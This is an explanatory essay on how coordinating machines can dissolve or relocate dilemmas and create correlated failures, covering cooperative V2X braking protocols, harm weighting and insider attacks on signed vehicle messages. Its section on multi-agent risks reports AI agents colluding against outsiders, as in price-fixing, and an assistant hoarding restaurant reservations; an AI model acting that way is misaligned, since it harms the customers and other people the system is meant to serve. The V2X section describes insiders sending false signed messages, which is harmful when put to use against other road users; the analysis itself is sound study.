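# Machine-to-Machine Coordination: When It Removes Dilemmas and When It Makes Failures Correlated

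## What coordination can remove and what it can add

In machine-to-machine coordination, two or more machines fit their actions together through messages, a common rule or a common controller. For example, a car may have a pedestrian in front of it and another car following too closely behind. If the first car brakes hard, it will avoid the pedestrian, but the second car may run into it and hurt people in both. Braking gently would give the second car room to stop, but the first would hit the pedestrian. If the first car sends a radio message the moment its brakes engage, and the second brakes on receiving it, without the delay of a human driver's reaction, hard braking may be safe for everyone.

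Neither car had that option alone. But the second car now brakes in response to a message, so a false message can make it brake unnecessarily. If every car on the road runs the same radio software, a fault in it affects them all. Coordination brings similar benefits and risks to aircraft, robotaxi fleets, trading programs, pricing software and AI agents.

### Duties that collide

TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Dilemma of Moral Overload* teaches engineering students that a dilemma has three parts: the agent ought to do A, ought to do B, and cannot do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* adds that the agent must be able to do each thing separately, and that neither duty may override the other. The last condition excludes many conflicts, including one from Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates imagines someone who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone mad.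 Returning it would honor a debt but put people in danger. Preventing harm matters more, so this conflict is not a genuine dilemma.

Many people would judge the braking car the same way, since the cars protect their occupants and the pedestrian has no such protection. Philosophers dispute whether genuine dilemmas exist; Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would rule them out. That dispute matters little for coordination, because even where one duty overrides the other, the overridden duty goes unmet and somebody may get hurt, so an option that met both would still have been better.

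Duties can also conflict between agents. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, describes situations in which one agent ought to do A and another ought to do B, and each can do its own duty, but A and B cannot both happen. For example, Sally and Frank have each promised their own daughter the same doll for her birthday tomorrow. The only store in town that carries the doll has one left, and neither parent knows about the other. McConnell counts only conflicts generated by a single moral theory, so two enemy soldiers who follow different codes do not qualify.

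McConnell uses the case against act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Sally and Frank can both follow the theory and still go to the same shelf, even though its admirers often praise it for never giving one person contradictory instructions. The philosopher Kurt Baier complained that a theory hardly coordinates people if following it leads them to frustrate one another.

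Coordination can dissolve a dilemma, decide it, or relocate it. It *dissolves* a dilemma by adding an option that meets both demands. If Sally and Frank had spoken by phone a week earlier, they might have ordered a second doll, and both would have kept their promises. A call on the night before the birthday can only *decide* which of them goes home without a doll, and one promise still gets broken. A store rule that the last doll goes to whoever reserved first would *relocate* the hard choice from the two parents to the person who wrote the rule, who made it before knowing whom it would disappoint. Accounts of coordinating machines tend to treat these outcomes as the same because all three remove the collision at the shelf.

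A common controller turns a conflict between two machines into a one-agent dilemma. McConnell argues that conflicts between two agents trouble moral theory less than one-agent dilemmas do, partly because nobody is in a position to choose the compound act "Sally does this and Frank does that." A common controller can choose the compound act for its machines. Suppose two cars meet at a one-lane bridge, each carrying a passenger who needs a hospital at once. If a single dispatch system steers both, it can choose who goes first, but one passenger must still wait, and the system's designers face the dilemma of deciding which one.

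### Enlarging the set of options

*Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, by the Delft University of Technology philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel, makes the best worked-out case for dissolving dilemmas by technical means. The paper, reprinted in PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics* (2014), starts from a definition by the economist Timur Kuran. Physical and practical constraints determine an agent's set of feasible options, X. Each of the agent's values sets a minimum that an acceptable option must reach. The options in X that reach every minimum form the moral opportunity set, Xm. When Xm is empty, whatever the agent does will violate one of its values, a state called *moral overload*.

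For the two cars without a radio link, X contains "brake hard", "brake gently" and everything in between. Braking hard fails the minimum for the people behind, braking gently fails the minimum for the pedestrian, and Xm is empty.

Most familiar responses do not change X. The agent can trade one value off against another, make up for today's failure by doing extra tomorrow, avoid situations that force a choice, or revise its values until some option satisfies them. The last response deserves suspicion. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected that changing a moral code to escape dilemmas always weakens it, and that putting the agent's peace of mind first abdicates morality. If a carmaker redefined "safe for the car behind" until hard braking qualified, the word "safe" would lose its meaning and nobody would be better protected.

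Even a well-justified choice in a dilemma usually leaves what philosophers call a *moral residue*, an unfulfilled duty and the regret or guilt that goes with it. Van den Hoven and colleagues treat that residue as a motive for invention. In their example, a parent ought to attend the neighbors' housewarming party and ought to look after the baby, but no sitter is available. A parent in ancient Greece could not have done both, but a baby monitor now makes it possible. In their notation, "A and B" is impossible with technology S and possible with the more advanced technology T. X has grown and Xm is no longer empty, so the parent can fulfill both duties without lowering a standard or ranking the neighbors against the baby.

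Van den Hoven and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus's 1980 principle that people ought to arrange their lives so that, whenever they have two duties, they can fulfil both. The principle is second-order, meaning that it is a duty about duties, and regulative, meaning that it sets an aim even where people cannot fully achieve it. In the simplest case, it forbids making two promises that cannot both be kept. Van den Hoven and colleagues extend it to engineers, arguing that engineers are responsible for building things that let other people do what they ought to do.

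Marcus's definition of consistency also fits their argument well. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone could obey all of them in all circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia fairly observes that this is no comfort to someone caught in a conflict in the actual world, but that observation has less force if engineers can make the actual world conflict-free.

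The argument applies better to baby monitors than to most things. Van den Hoven and colleagues concede that progress on one value can come with decline on another: modern farming yields more grain per acre but less per unit of energy. New options can also have new side effects. Nuclear power can supply energy reliably and cut greenhouse gas emissions, but it leaves future generations with waste they must store for thousands of years. In the terms used above, this relocates the dilemma to people who are not yet alive. Prenatal testing gives parents a choice, and with it a conflict, that they did not have before. Van den Hoven and colleagues also say that someone needs to establish independently whether precision weapons achieve both the military effect and the reduction in civilian deaths they are meant to. An option that exists only in a design is not yet in X. The radio link between the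 two cars, for example, enlarges X only if the message arrives in time and the second car can brake as hard as the first.

*Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic: myths, false dilemmas, and moral overload* points out that moral conflicts often arise from earlier bad decisions, such as cuts to health care budgets that made painful choices more likely once a pandemic came. The second car's driver made such a decision by following too closely. A longer gap would have prevented the dilemma without radio messages that someone could forge. A fair assessment of coordination therefore compares it with the best uncoordinated remedy as well as with the crash.

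### When each agent's best choice leaves all of them worse off

Some traps involve no clash of duties. In a *social dilemma*, each agent does best for itself by a choice that leaves everyone worse off when everyone makes it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two delivery companies share a narrow street. Each can spread its vans over the day (cooperate) or send them all at the busiest and most profitable hour (defect). The payoffs, with company A's first, might be these:

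| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting either way, and the same reasoning holds for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

Mutual defection is the game's only *equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither company can gain by changing only its own. If both defect, each gets 1, and a company that switches to cooperation gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 3, but a company that switches to defection gets 5. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting.

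Unlike with the braking cars, messages alone do not help here. The companies can promise each other to spread out their vans, but defecting against a company that keeps its promise still yields 5 rather than 3. Something has to change the payoffs or the options. An enforceable contract with a penalty of more than 2 for defecting would bring the 5 below 3 and the 1 below 0, making cooperation the better choice whatever the other company does. A common controller that schedules all the vans would also work.

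An outcome that is better for both companies isn't necessarily better for everyone else. If the players are instead rival shops and "cooperate" means "keep the price high," the payoffs are the same and each shop still gains by moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3, but now their customers pay more.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In *conflict*, agents whose goals differ but overlap fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people wanted them to compete.

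Driving on the left and driving on the right are both safe conventions, but mixing them is deadly. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this kind of miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model that has long been superseded. They trained one on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. Another model described street scenes to both. The trained models failed to leave the emergency vehicle a clear path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 failures without the special training. Better reasoning in either model would not obviously have helped, because each was correctly following a rule that was incompatible with the other's. Communication would help when agents want the same thing. One can announce what it will do and the rest can adjust, since the leader has no reason to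 lie and the followers have no reason to deviate.

Conflict is harder to resolve. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. Examples include mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and possibly a digital assistant reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They also cite a 2024 test in which 15 language models managed shared resources, including a fishery and a common pasture. Even the most advanced models of the time kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases.

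Collusion usually means secret cooperation at the expense of someone outside the group. The classic case is price-fixing. Unlike miscoordination and conflict, collusion involves successful coordination, so faster and more reliable communication helps machines collude as well as cooperate harmlessly. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, but warn that greater capability may make the outcomes of conflict and collusion worse.

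Hammond and colleagues note that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause or process as well as through explicit communication. For example, two shops that buy the same pricing software may move their prices together without communicating.

### Failing together

Breakdowns can be correlated for the same reason. When the software in a fleet of vehicles crashes everywhere at once, the cause is that the vehicles depend on the same thing, not miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Hammond and colleagues therefore list correlated failures under the risks of networks, apart from the three failures above. *Correlated failure* means that machines fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. A short formula shows how much difference this makes.

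Take n machines, each of which is out of action a fraction p of the time. On average np of them are out at any moment, whether or not their failures have anything to do with each other. The correlation shows up in the variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average. A single machine contributes p(1−p). If r is the correlation between any two machines, each pair adds a further 2r·p(1−p), and there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. The total is

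Var = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)r]

The bracket equals 1 when r = 0, in which case the machines' troubles largely average out, and it rises to n when r = 1. Because (n−1) multiplies r, a correlation too small to notice between two machines can dominate the behavior of a large group.

If each of 1,000 vehicles stands still 0.1 percent of the time, one vehicle is standing still on average. If the stops are independent, the variance of the number standing still is about 1, and ten or more vehicles stand still together about one ten-millionth of the time, or some three seconds a year. If a single common cause accounts for every stop, the variance is about 999, and all 1,000 vehicles stand still together 0.1 percent of the time, or almost nine hours a year.

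| | Independent stops | Single common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number standing still | 1 | 1 |
| Share of time with none standing still | about 37% | 99.9% |
| Share of time with ten or more standing still | about 0.00001% | 0.1% |
| Share of time with all 1,000 standing still | effectively zero | 0.1% |

The second row of figures is the misleading one. For most of the year the fleet with the common cause has the better record, because on almost any day an observer would see every vehicle moving. Tests of a single vehicle cannot reveal the difference either, because they measure only p, which is the same in both fleets, and not r.

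Real fleets fall somewhere between the two columns, and even a small correlation can cause trouble. Suppose that 99 percent of each vehicle's standing time has its own separate cause, and the remaining 1 percent comes from an outage that halts the whole fleet. The correlation r is then only about 0.01, but this multiplies the variance by eleven, and the outage stops all 1,000 vehicles together for about five minutes a year. Frequent small clusters of stopped vehicles, which a city might barely notice, could produce the same r and the same variance, so the variance alone cannot be used to tell the two patterns apart.

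How much correlation matters depends on whether harm grows faster than the number of failures. It probably does for stalled vehicles, because traffic can get around one, but several hundred can block the streets that ambulances and repair crews need. If each failure does its damage separately, two fleets with the same average number of failures do the same expected harm. Coordination can also push the correlation r below zero. For example, an operator can stagger maintenance so that one vehicle's absence makes another's less likely. Correlation depends on what the machines share and how they use it, so it has to be worked out case by case.

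Three questions therefore apply to any group of coordinating machines. What option did coordination add that no machine had alone? What did the machines come to share to gain that option? What happened, or would happen, when the shared thing failed or someone misused it?

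## Cars that agree how to brake

Braking cars are the strongest road example of coordination removing a dilemma, because simple arithmetic shows how much room a message saves. Suppose two cars are traveling at 25 meters per second (90 km/h) and can brake equally hard. Once the brakes engage, both need the same distance to stop. But the rear car keeps going at full speed until its own brakes engage, so the smallest gap that prevents a collision is

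gap = speed × delay

A driver who takes one second to react needs a gap of 25 meters. A car that brakes 0.1 seconds after the one ahead, in response to a radio message, needs 2.5 meters. If the gap is 10 meters, the human driver will hit the front car, but the connected car will stop in time. When the following car is connected, the front car can brake as hard as it must to protect the pedestrian without endangering anyone behind, which removes the dilemma.

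The result depends on both cars having equal brakes. If the front car can slow down by 8 m/s every second and the rear car by only 6, they need 39 and 52 meters to stop, and a message can't remove that 13-meter difference. The rear car then needs a gap of 38 meters with a one-second delay and 15.5 meters with the message. The message shortens the required gap by 22.5 meters, but tailgating is still unsafe.

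A radar or camera on the rear car can also shorten the delay, because it can detect that the car ahead is braking even if that car has no radio. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2025) simulates highway drivers who receive alerts from such sensors or from V2X (vehicle-to-everything) radio. It assumes that an unaided driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and an alerted one 0.75 seconds. The sensors need another 0.1 seconds to detect the braking, and a radio message takes at most about as long, so radio has almost no advantage for two cars.

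The advantage appears in a line of cars, because each car blocks the view of the sensors behind it. If the first car brakes, sensors alert the third driver only after the second car brakes too, so the third car brakes about 1.7 seconds after the first. A radio message sent directly from the first car cuts that delay to about 0.85 seconds. At 130 km/h, the average speed in the simulation, a car travels 31 meters in the time saved.

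### The car in the middle

With three cars in a line, a faster reaction may not be enough. If the middle car brakes too gently, it hits the front car. If it brakes too hard, the rear car hits it. Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2023), in *Ethical V2X*, worked through an example with these numbers:

| | Front car | Middle car | Rear car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 m/s | 18 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Gap to the car ahead | – | 12 m | 10 m |
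| Starts braking after | 0 s | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| Hardest possible braking | 6 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

The middle car can avoid both collisions by braking at between 4.46 and 5.34 m/s². The distances here are measured from the middle car's position when the emergency begins, and they ignore the lengths of the cars. The front car stops at 45.3 meters, and the rear car, braking as hard as it can, stops at 39.3 meters. The middle car therefore has to stop in the six meters between those points. If it brakes at its full 7 m/s², it stops at 32.1 meters and the rear car hits it.

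Faster messages alone wouldn't solve this. Even if both following cars braked as hard as they could after only 0.1 seconds, they would still collide at about 2 m/s, because the middle car would stop at 24.9 meters and the rear car would need 25.3. The new option is for the middle car to brake less hard than it can, but its computer needs information about the rear car to choose the right rate. Radar can measure the rear car's distance and speed, but not how hard it can brake or when it will start.

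Cooperation lets autonomous cars drive closer together safely, but it is not the only way for them to drive safely. Sidorenko and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that autonomous cars must cooperate to drive ethically and, in their subtitle, call cooperative driving "the only ethical path to multi-vehicle safety". With the same delays, a rear gap of about 17 meters instead of 10 would let the middle car brake at full force without being in the rear car's way. In later work, they argue that excessive gaps are impractical because they waste road space, which is reasonable as an argument about traffic.

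### An agreement made before the emergency

Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2024), in *Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving*, turned the idea into a protocol that allows for unreliable radio. It works as follows:

1. While driving normally, the cars exchange the information that the calculation needs, such as speeds, positions, masses and braking capacities. They also agree on the times at which the middle and rear cars will start braking if the front car has an emergency.
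2. When the emergency comes, the front car brakes as hard as it can and sends a warning at regular intervals.
3. The radio channel loses each warning with some probability, so the other two cars may receive their first warning at different times.
4. A car that receives a warning before its agreed time waits until that time. Then the rear car brakes as hard as it can and the middle car brakes at a reduced rate, which its computer has chosen to keep the expected harm low.

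The agreed wait after a warning fixes when the rear car starts braking, and the middle car's reduced braking rate is right only for that starting time. It also leaves time for a repeat to arrive if a warning is lost. The wait can be short. In their 2023 paper, Sidorenko and colleagues estimated that with warnings every 0.1 seconds and a low loss rate, waits of about 0.14 and 0.16 seconds would make the plan fail in only one emergency in a hundred.

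In the alternative, called normal braking, each car brakes as hard as it can as soon as it receives a warning, rather than at an agreed time.

To compare the two, Sidorenko and colleagues need a measure of how bad a crash is. For the front car in a collision with the middle car, they define harm as

H₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × (v₂ − v₁)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the front and middle cars and v₁ and v₂ are their speeds just before impact. This is the amount by which the collision would change the front car's speed if the two cars did not bounce apart. The lighter vehicle gets the larger share. For example, if a van of 4.5 tonnes hits a car of 1.5 tonnes with a speed difference of 10 m/s, the car's harm is 7.5 and the van's is 2.5.

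Sidorenko and colleagues require the risk of agreed braking to be no higher than that of normal braking. Risk here is expected harm, the sum of the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. The outcomes differ in when a warning gets through. If the channel loses one warning in ten, a car receives the first warning 90 percent of the time, has to wait for the second 9 percent of the time, and for the third 0.9 percent of the time.

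### Three simulated emergencies

They then simulated three situations, counting harm to all three cars equally.

| | Normal braking | Agreed braking |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1: probability of no accident | above 80% | 100% |
| Example 2: probability of no accident | about 15% | 94% |
| Example 2: risk | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| Example 3: probability of no accident | 1.8% | 0% |
| Example 3: probability of total harm no higher than 2 | 1.8% | 88.7% |

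In the first example, the gaps between the cars were fairly comfortable, and any braking rate between 3.9 and 6.8 m/s² for the middle car raised the probability of no accident to 100 percent. The rate did not have to be precise, which matters because real brakes and road surfaces vary.

In the second example, the agreed braking time was the moment the first warning could arrive, so the cars gained nothing from waiting. If the middle car had then braked at full force, agreed braking would have carried the same risk as normal braking. Agreed braking made the risk almost fifteen times lower only because the middle car braked more gently.

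In the third example, agreed braking could not prevent a collision. It gave up a 1.8 percent chance of avoiding the crash altogether in exchange for an 88.7 percent chance of a mild one. Most people would probably take that trade, but coordination settled the dilemma without removing it. The 88.7 percent figure also depends on how much harm counts as tolerable. Sidorenko and colleagues introduced the limit of 2 after noting that agreed braking did worse by the stricter standard of no harm at all.

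All three simulations assumed that the computers had exact positions and that the chance of losing a message did not depend on distance. Sidorenko and colleagues planned to relax both assumptions next. The simulations also left out on-board sensors, which would let a car that missed every warning react when the car ahead braked. Leaving out the sensors probably makes normal braking look worse than it would be in practice.

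### When one car gets the warning late

If both warnings come late, both cars fall back on normal braking. The situation is harder to handle when only one warning comes late, because neither car can tell that the other's warning is missing.

The three cars in the table above have agreed times of 0.5 seconds for the middle car and 0.8 seconds for the rear car. Suppose first that the rear car's warning is late. The middle car keeps to the agreement and brakes at 4.9 m/s², near the center of the safe range. It stops at 42.1 meters, with 2.7 meters to spare behind it. The rear car travels at 20 m/s, so if it starts braking more than 0.14 seconds late, it uses up that margin and hits the middle car. If it starts more than 0.3 seconds late, no braking rate for the middle car could have prevented a collision.

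Suppose that the rear car receives its warning after 0.1 seconds, but the middle car's first warning arrives after 0.6 seconds, just too late. Under the protocol's rules, the middle car brakes at full force and stops at 33.9 meters. The rear car, though already warned, keeps waiting for its agreed braking time. It then can't stop before 39.3 meters, so it hits the middle car. The agreement causes this crash, because under normal braking the rear car would have braked at 0.1 seconds and stopped more than eight meters short of the middle car.

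The fallback rule also contributed to the collision because it made the middle car brake at full force after a late warning, while the car behind was still following the agreement. At 0.6 seconds, the middle car could still have avoided both neighbors by braking at between 4.7 and 5.7 m/s².

Sidorenko and colleagues include these cases in the risk calculation, weighted by how likely they are. That is sensible, but a protocol can then lower overall risk while making some emergencies worse. Every car running the protocol also has the same weakness. Heavy radio interference on a busy road could delay warnings for many groups of cars at once, so those failures would be correlated.

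### Letting the braking rate change

In the 2023 and 2024 papers, the middle car picks one braking rate and holds it until it stops. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) let the rate change from moment to moment. They trained a program by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score. The score fell with collisions, near collisions and jerky braking, and rose when all three cars stopped safely.

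Wang and colleagues added a check because it is hard to inspect how a trained network reaches its decisions. When the emergency begins, the middle car's computer predicts the harm from the learned policy and from the best constant rate, then uses the option with less predicted harm. The researchers tested this hybrid, with two learning algorithms, on 10,000 random emergencies with gaps of 5 to 10 meters and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s.

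| | Emergencies with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| All cars brake as hard as they can | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Middle car uses the best constant rate | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Hybrid, first algorithm | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Hybrid, second algorithm | 59.7% | 5.6 |

(Harm in this table uses the square of the speed difference, so the numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

Braking at the constant rate made crashes much milder but prevented few of them. The hybrid prevented more, but still ended in a collision in three out of five emergencies. The test was deliberately hard because the rear car started braking 0.8 seconds after the front car. At 20 m/s, that delay requires a gap of 16 meters even when both cars have equal brakes. Following at 5 to 10 meters uses up the safety that the radio link could have provided.

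The check proved useful in a separate test with a partly trained program. Without the check, the program led to fewer collisions than the constant rate (75 percent against 85) but higher average harm (12.2 against 9.9), because its collisions were worse. With the check, both figures were lower than those for the constant rate.

One learned policy also made the middle car speed up before braking at full force. The front car had been going faster than the middle one, so there was briefly room ahead, and using it kept the middle car away from the car behind. This may well be the best response if every number in the messages is right, but it is about the worst if the front car brakes harder than its messages indicated.

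### Passing a warning along

Cooperation can also help when the middle car only passes on a message. In *LAST-V2X*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built software that turns plain-language descriptions of traffic into tests in a driving simulator. In one test from October 2026, the lead car of three brakes hard. The third car is out of the lead car's radio range and can't see it because the middle car blocks the view.

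When the middle car relayed the warning, the third car braked 1.49 seconds after the lead car and stayed at least 22.7 meters from the car in front. None of the ten runs ended in a collision. Without the relay, the third car braked only once it could see the problem, after 3.52 seconds, and crashed in seven of ten runs. When the middle car had no V2X equipment, the third car braked after 4.21 seconds and crashed in nine of ten.

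With only ten runs, the difference between zero and seven collisions is meaningful, but the difference between seven and nine could be chance. The main finding is that the relay gained two seconds, far more than the fractions of a second at stake in the braking protocol. The relay required no agreement about braking rates, no masses and no harm formula, and it gave the third car an option that its own sensors could not. However, the third car now depends on the middle car's radio and would respond to a false warning as readily as to a true one.

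Wu and colleagues also ran 50 tests, most of them with deliberate communication faults. In the first round, only seven led to a safety failure that they could attribute to communication. Most missing or outdated messages did no harm, because the software could detect that its information was old or tolerate the gap. Wrong information that looked current was more likely to change what a car did.

### Cars and people outside the agreement

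A V2X warning works only if both the sender and the receiver have a radio. If 30 percent of cars have one and those cars are distributed randomly in traffic, the chance that two given cars both have one is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. The three-car protocol needs three equipped cars in a row.

| Share of cars equipped | A given car has a sensor that works alone | Two cars both have radios | Three cars all have radios |
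|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% |

The second column shows why on-board sensors prevent more collisions early on. In the highway simulation by Lucas-Estañ and colleagues, V2X prevented more collisions than sensors only once more than about 20 percent of cars had it. Preventing half of all collisions would require sensors in 66 percent of cars, V2X in 55 percent, or both in 45 percent. The first buyers of V2X get little from it, so each buyer has a reason to wait for the others. The exception is a group that travels together, such as a convoy of trucks from one company, because its owner can equip every vehicle at once.

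A crossing test by Wu and colleagues shows the same dependence. When two cars on a collision course both had V2X, the later one yielded in all ten runs and they stayed at least 12.7 meters apart on average. When only one had it, they passed 5.6 meters apart on average and touched in two of ten runs, the same as when neither did.

Traffic today is at the left end of the table. In November 2025 Lucas-Estañ and colleagues described V2X deployment as only beginning, while driver-assistance sensors were already in more than 30 percent of the world's vehicles. The results for the braking protocol, the learned policies and the relay all come from simulations.

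Even if every car had V2X, the pedestrian would take no part in the agreement. The protocol protects the pedestrian indirectly, because the front car always brakes as hard as it can and the other two have to adapt. But the harm total in the simulations covers only the three cars. If the middle car runs into the front car, it pushes that car forward, possibly into the person it stopped for. In the collision model that Sidorenko and colleagues use, a stationary car hit at 5 m/s by another of equal mass can move off at more than 3 m/s. A braking plan could therefore reduce the total harm to the cars while increasing the danger to the pedestrian. The 2024 framework could include a pedestrian in the total, but the published examples don't.

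### Were trolley cases ever a good guide?

In the best-known trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Since about 2015, many journalists and researchers have posed similar dilemmas about self-driving cars. The Moral Machine, an online survey from MIT, collected about 40 million answers about whom a car should hit when it must hit someone.

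Many philosophers think the trolley problem was a poor guide to vehicle ethics from the start. As Nyholm recounts in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich argued that a car going too fast to avoid a crash will also be going too fast to make a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall argued that braking hard is always safer than swerving if the car's brakes work. Noah Goodall, and Nyholm with Jilles Smids, objected that trolley cases stipulate what will happen, whereas designers of real cars have to deal with probabilities and legal responsibility. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), called the dilemmas "overhyped" and thought automated cars should usually drive carefully enough to avoid them.

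Geoff Keeling replied that trolley cases are idealizations, like the ideal gas law in physics. No real gas obeys the law exactly, and we can learn from a trolley case which values should guide a car even if we don't expect the case to occur on the road. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White added that the early trolley literature contains useful distinctions, such as between bystanders and people already involved in a dangerous situation.

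The braking protocol partly supports each side. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez quote Keeling's definition of a trolley case. The definition requires that no available action can satisfy everyone's interests. In the first simulation, normal braking sometimes ended in a crash, but an action that satisfied everyone was available. A survey about whom to sacrifice could not have revealed it, because such surveys fix the options in advance. This supports the critics, especially the philosopher Allen Wood, who complained that the real moral issue in such cases is usually how anyone allowed the situation to arise.

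However, the protocol weakens two of the critics' arguments. A car may have no time to choose during an emergency, but engineers can choose a rule years beforehand and the cars can settle the details minutes beforehand. And "brake hard" is bad advice for the middle car in the worked example, which avoids a crash only by braking less hard than it can. In the third simulation, some crash was unavoidable, so the question of who should bear the harm remains. Keeling's idealizations may help answer it, provided that nobody treats such cases as typical.

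### Whose harm counts

The 2023 paper contains a second example in which the question is unavoidable. The speeds and brakes are the same as before, but the gaps are only 5 and 7 meters. The front car stops at 38.3 meters and the rear car can't stop before 42.3, so there is no room for the middle car between them, and it will be in a collision however hard it brakes. If it brakes at less than 4.14 m/s², it hits the front car and the rear car avoids the collision. If it brakes at more than 6.62 m/s², the rear car hits it and the front car avoids the collision. At any rate in between, all three cars collide.

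Which rate is best depends on how much each car's harm matters. Sidorenko and colleagues give each car a weight W and minimize the weighted total

H = W₁H₁ + W₂H₂ + W₃H₃

The paper treats the principles for choosing the weights as outside its scope. That is fair for an engineering paper, but it means that whoever sets the weights, rather than the cars on the road, must resolve the hardest part of the dilemma.

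Setting all the weights to 1, as the simulations do, is also a choice. In a single collision, the two harms then add up to the speed difference, whatever the masses, so the total no longer depends on which vehicle takes the larger share. Equal weights also count vehicles rather than people, so a bus with forty passengers matters as much as a car with one. They also ignore fault, although Nyholm reports that Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both think a person who created the danger may have to bear more of the risk. If the rear driver caused the problem by tailgating, equal weights can make the middle car move closer to the front car for the tailgater's benefit.

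Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues argue that such questions are political rather than moral. In their terms, a moral question asks what I should do about other people's interests, and a political one asks what we should do about our common ends and the means we have. A driver in an emergency faces a moral question. Which values the law should require in every car's software is a political question, which a community has to settle for itself even though its members disagree about morality. Someone who doesn't accept their whole theory could still think that choosing the weights is a political question. The three braking plans have to match, so the cars can't each use their own weights, and some carmaker, standards body or legislature has to choose for everyone.

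Letting owners set the weight their car broadcasts would not work. Nyholm describes survey results in which people wanted other people's cars to minimize total harm but their own car to protect its passengers. Each owner would therefore have a reason to raise the weight, and once all had done so, the weights would no longer distinguish one car from another.

The incentive to mislead about the weights also applies to braking ability. Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020) point out in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* that even cars with competing goals share an interest in not crashing. As long as every car can stop safely, honest messages serve them all, but their interests diverge when space runs short. For example, if the rear car understates how hard it can brake, the middle car will brake more gently. This gives the rear car more room but leaves less between the two cars ahead, and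 the middle car's computer has no independent way to check the rear car's figure.

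## False messages between trusted vehicles

A rear car that belongs to the system can send a correctly signed message that understates how hard it can brake. Security engineers call such a sender an *insider*. Insiders are the hardest problem in V2X security because the first line of defense blocks only outsiders.

### What a signature proves

The most common V2X message in North America is the *basic safety message*, which a car broadcasts about ten times a second to every receiver in range. *VASP* (Ansari, Petit and colleagues, 2023) lists its contents: a counter, a temporary identifier, the time, and the car's position, speed, heading, steering angle, acceleration, rate of turn, brake status, length and width.

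Safety software in the receiving car acts on these numbers. An emergency-brake application, for example, raises a warning if the sender has set its hard-braking flag, is in front, and is within a certain distance. The receiving car supplies only its own position and heading, and everything else comes from the sender.

The US security standard, IEEE 1609.2, protects the messages with digital signatures. Rochester Institute of Technology's *Introduction to Connected Vehicle Security* (2026) explains how they work. Each car has a private key and a certificate, in which an authority vouches for the matching public key. The sender computes a signature from the message and its private key. The receiver uses the public key to check that the signature fits the message, and the certificate to check that the authority approved the sender. If anyone alters the message on the way, the signature check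 fails. An outsider without a certificate can listen or jam the channel, but can't send a message that other cars will accept.

A message's signature proves which certificate holder sent it and that nobody has changed it since. Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues point out in *VEHIGAN* that the signature can't prove the content is true. A false message with a valid signature may come from an owner who has tampered with a car, a criminal who has taken over someone else's, or a car with a broken sensor.

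A car that always used the same certificate would be easy to track, so cars use short-term certificates, called *pseudonyms*, and change them about every five minutes. Rochester Institute of Technology estimates that each car needs about 1,040 a year, or 20 a week. At that rate, the 297 million vehicles registered in the United States would need 309 billion a year.

Every car relies on the same signature method, so it is also a possible common cause of failure. Quantum computers could eventually break the current method, and the mainstream replacements add too much data to each message to be used easily over V2X radio. Cars stay on the road for about 15 years, and if someone broke the method in that time, outsiders could pose as any car in the system.

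### What insiders can make other cars do

VASP is a simulation platform with 68 attacks, some of which target the emergency-brake application and another application that warns of collisions at intersections. In the simplest attacks, a car misreports its own movement. If it reports too high a speed near an intersection, other cars wait for it unnecessarily. If it reports too low a speed, other cars may calculate that they have time to cross when they don't. Ansari and colleagues rate this as high risk because the resulting crash could be fatal.

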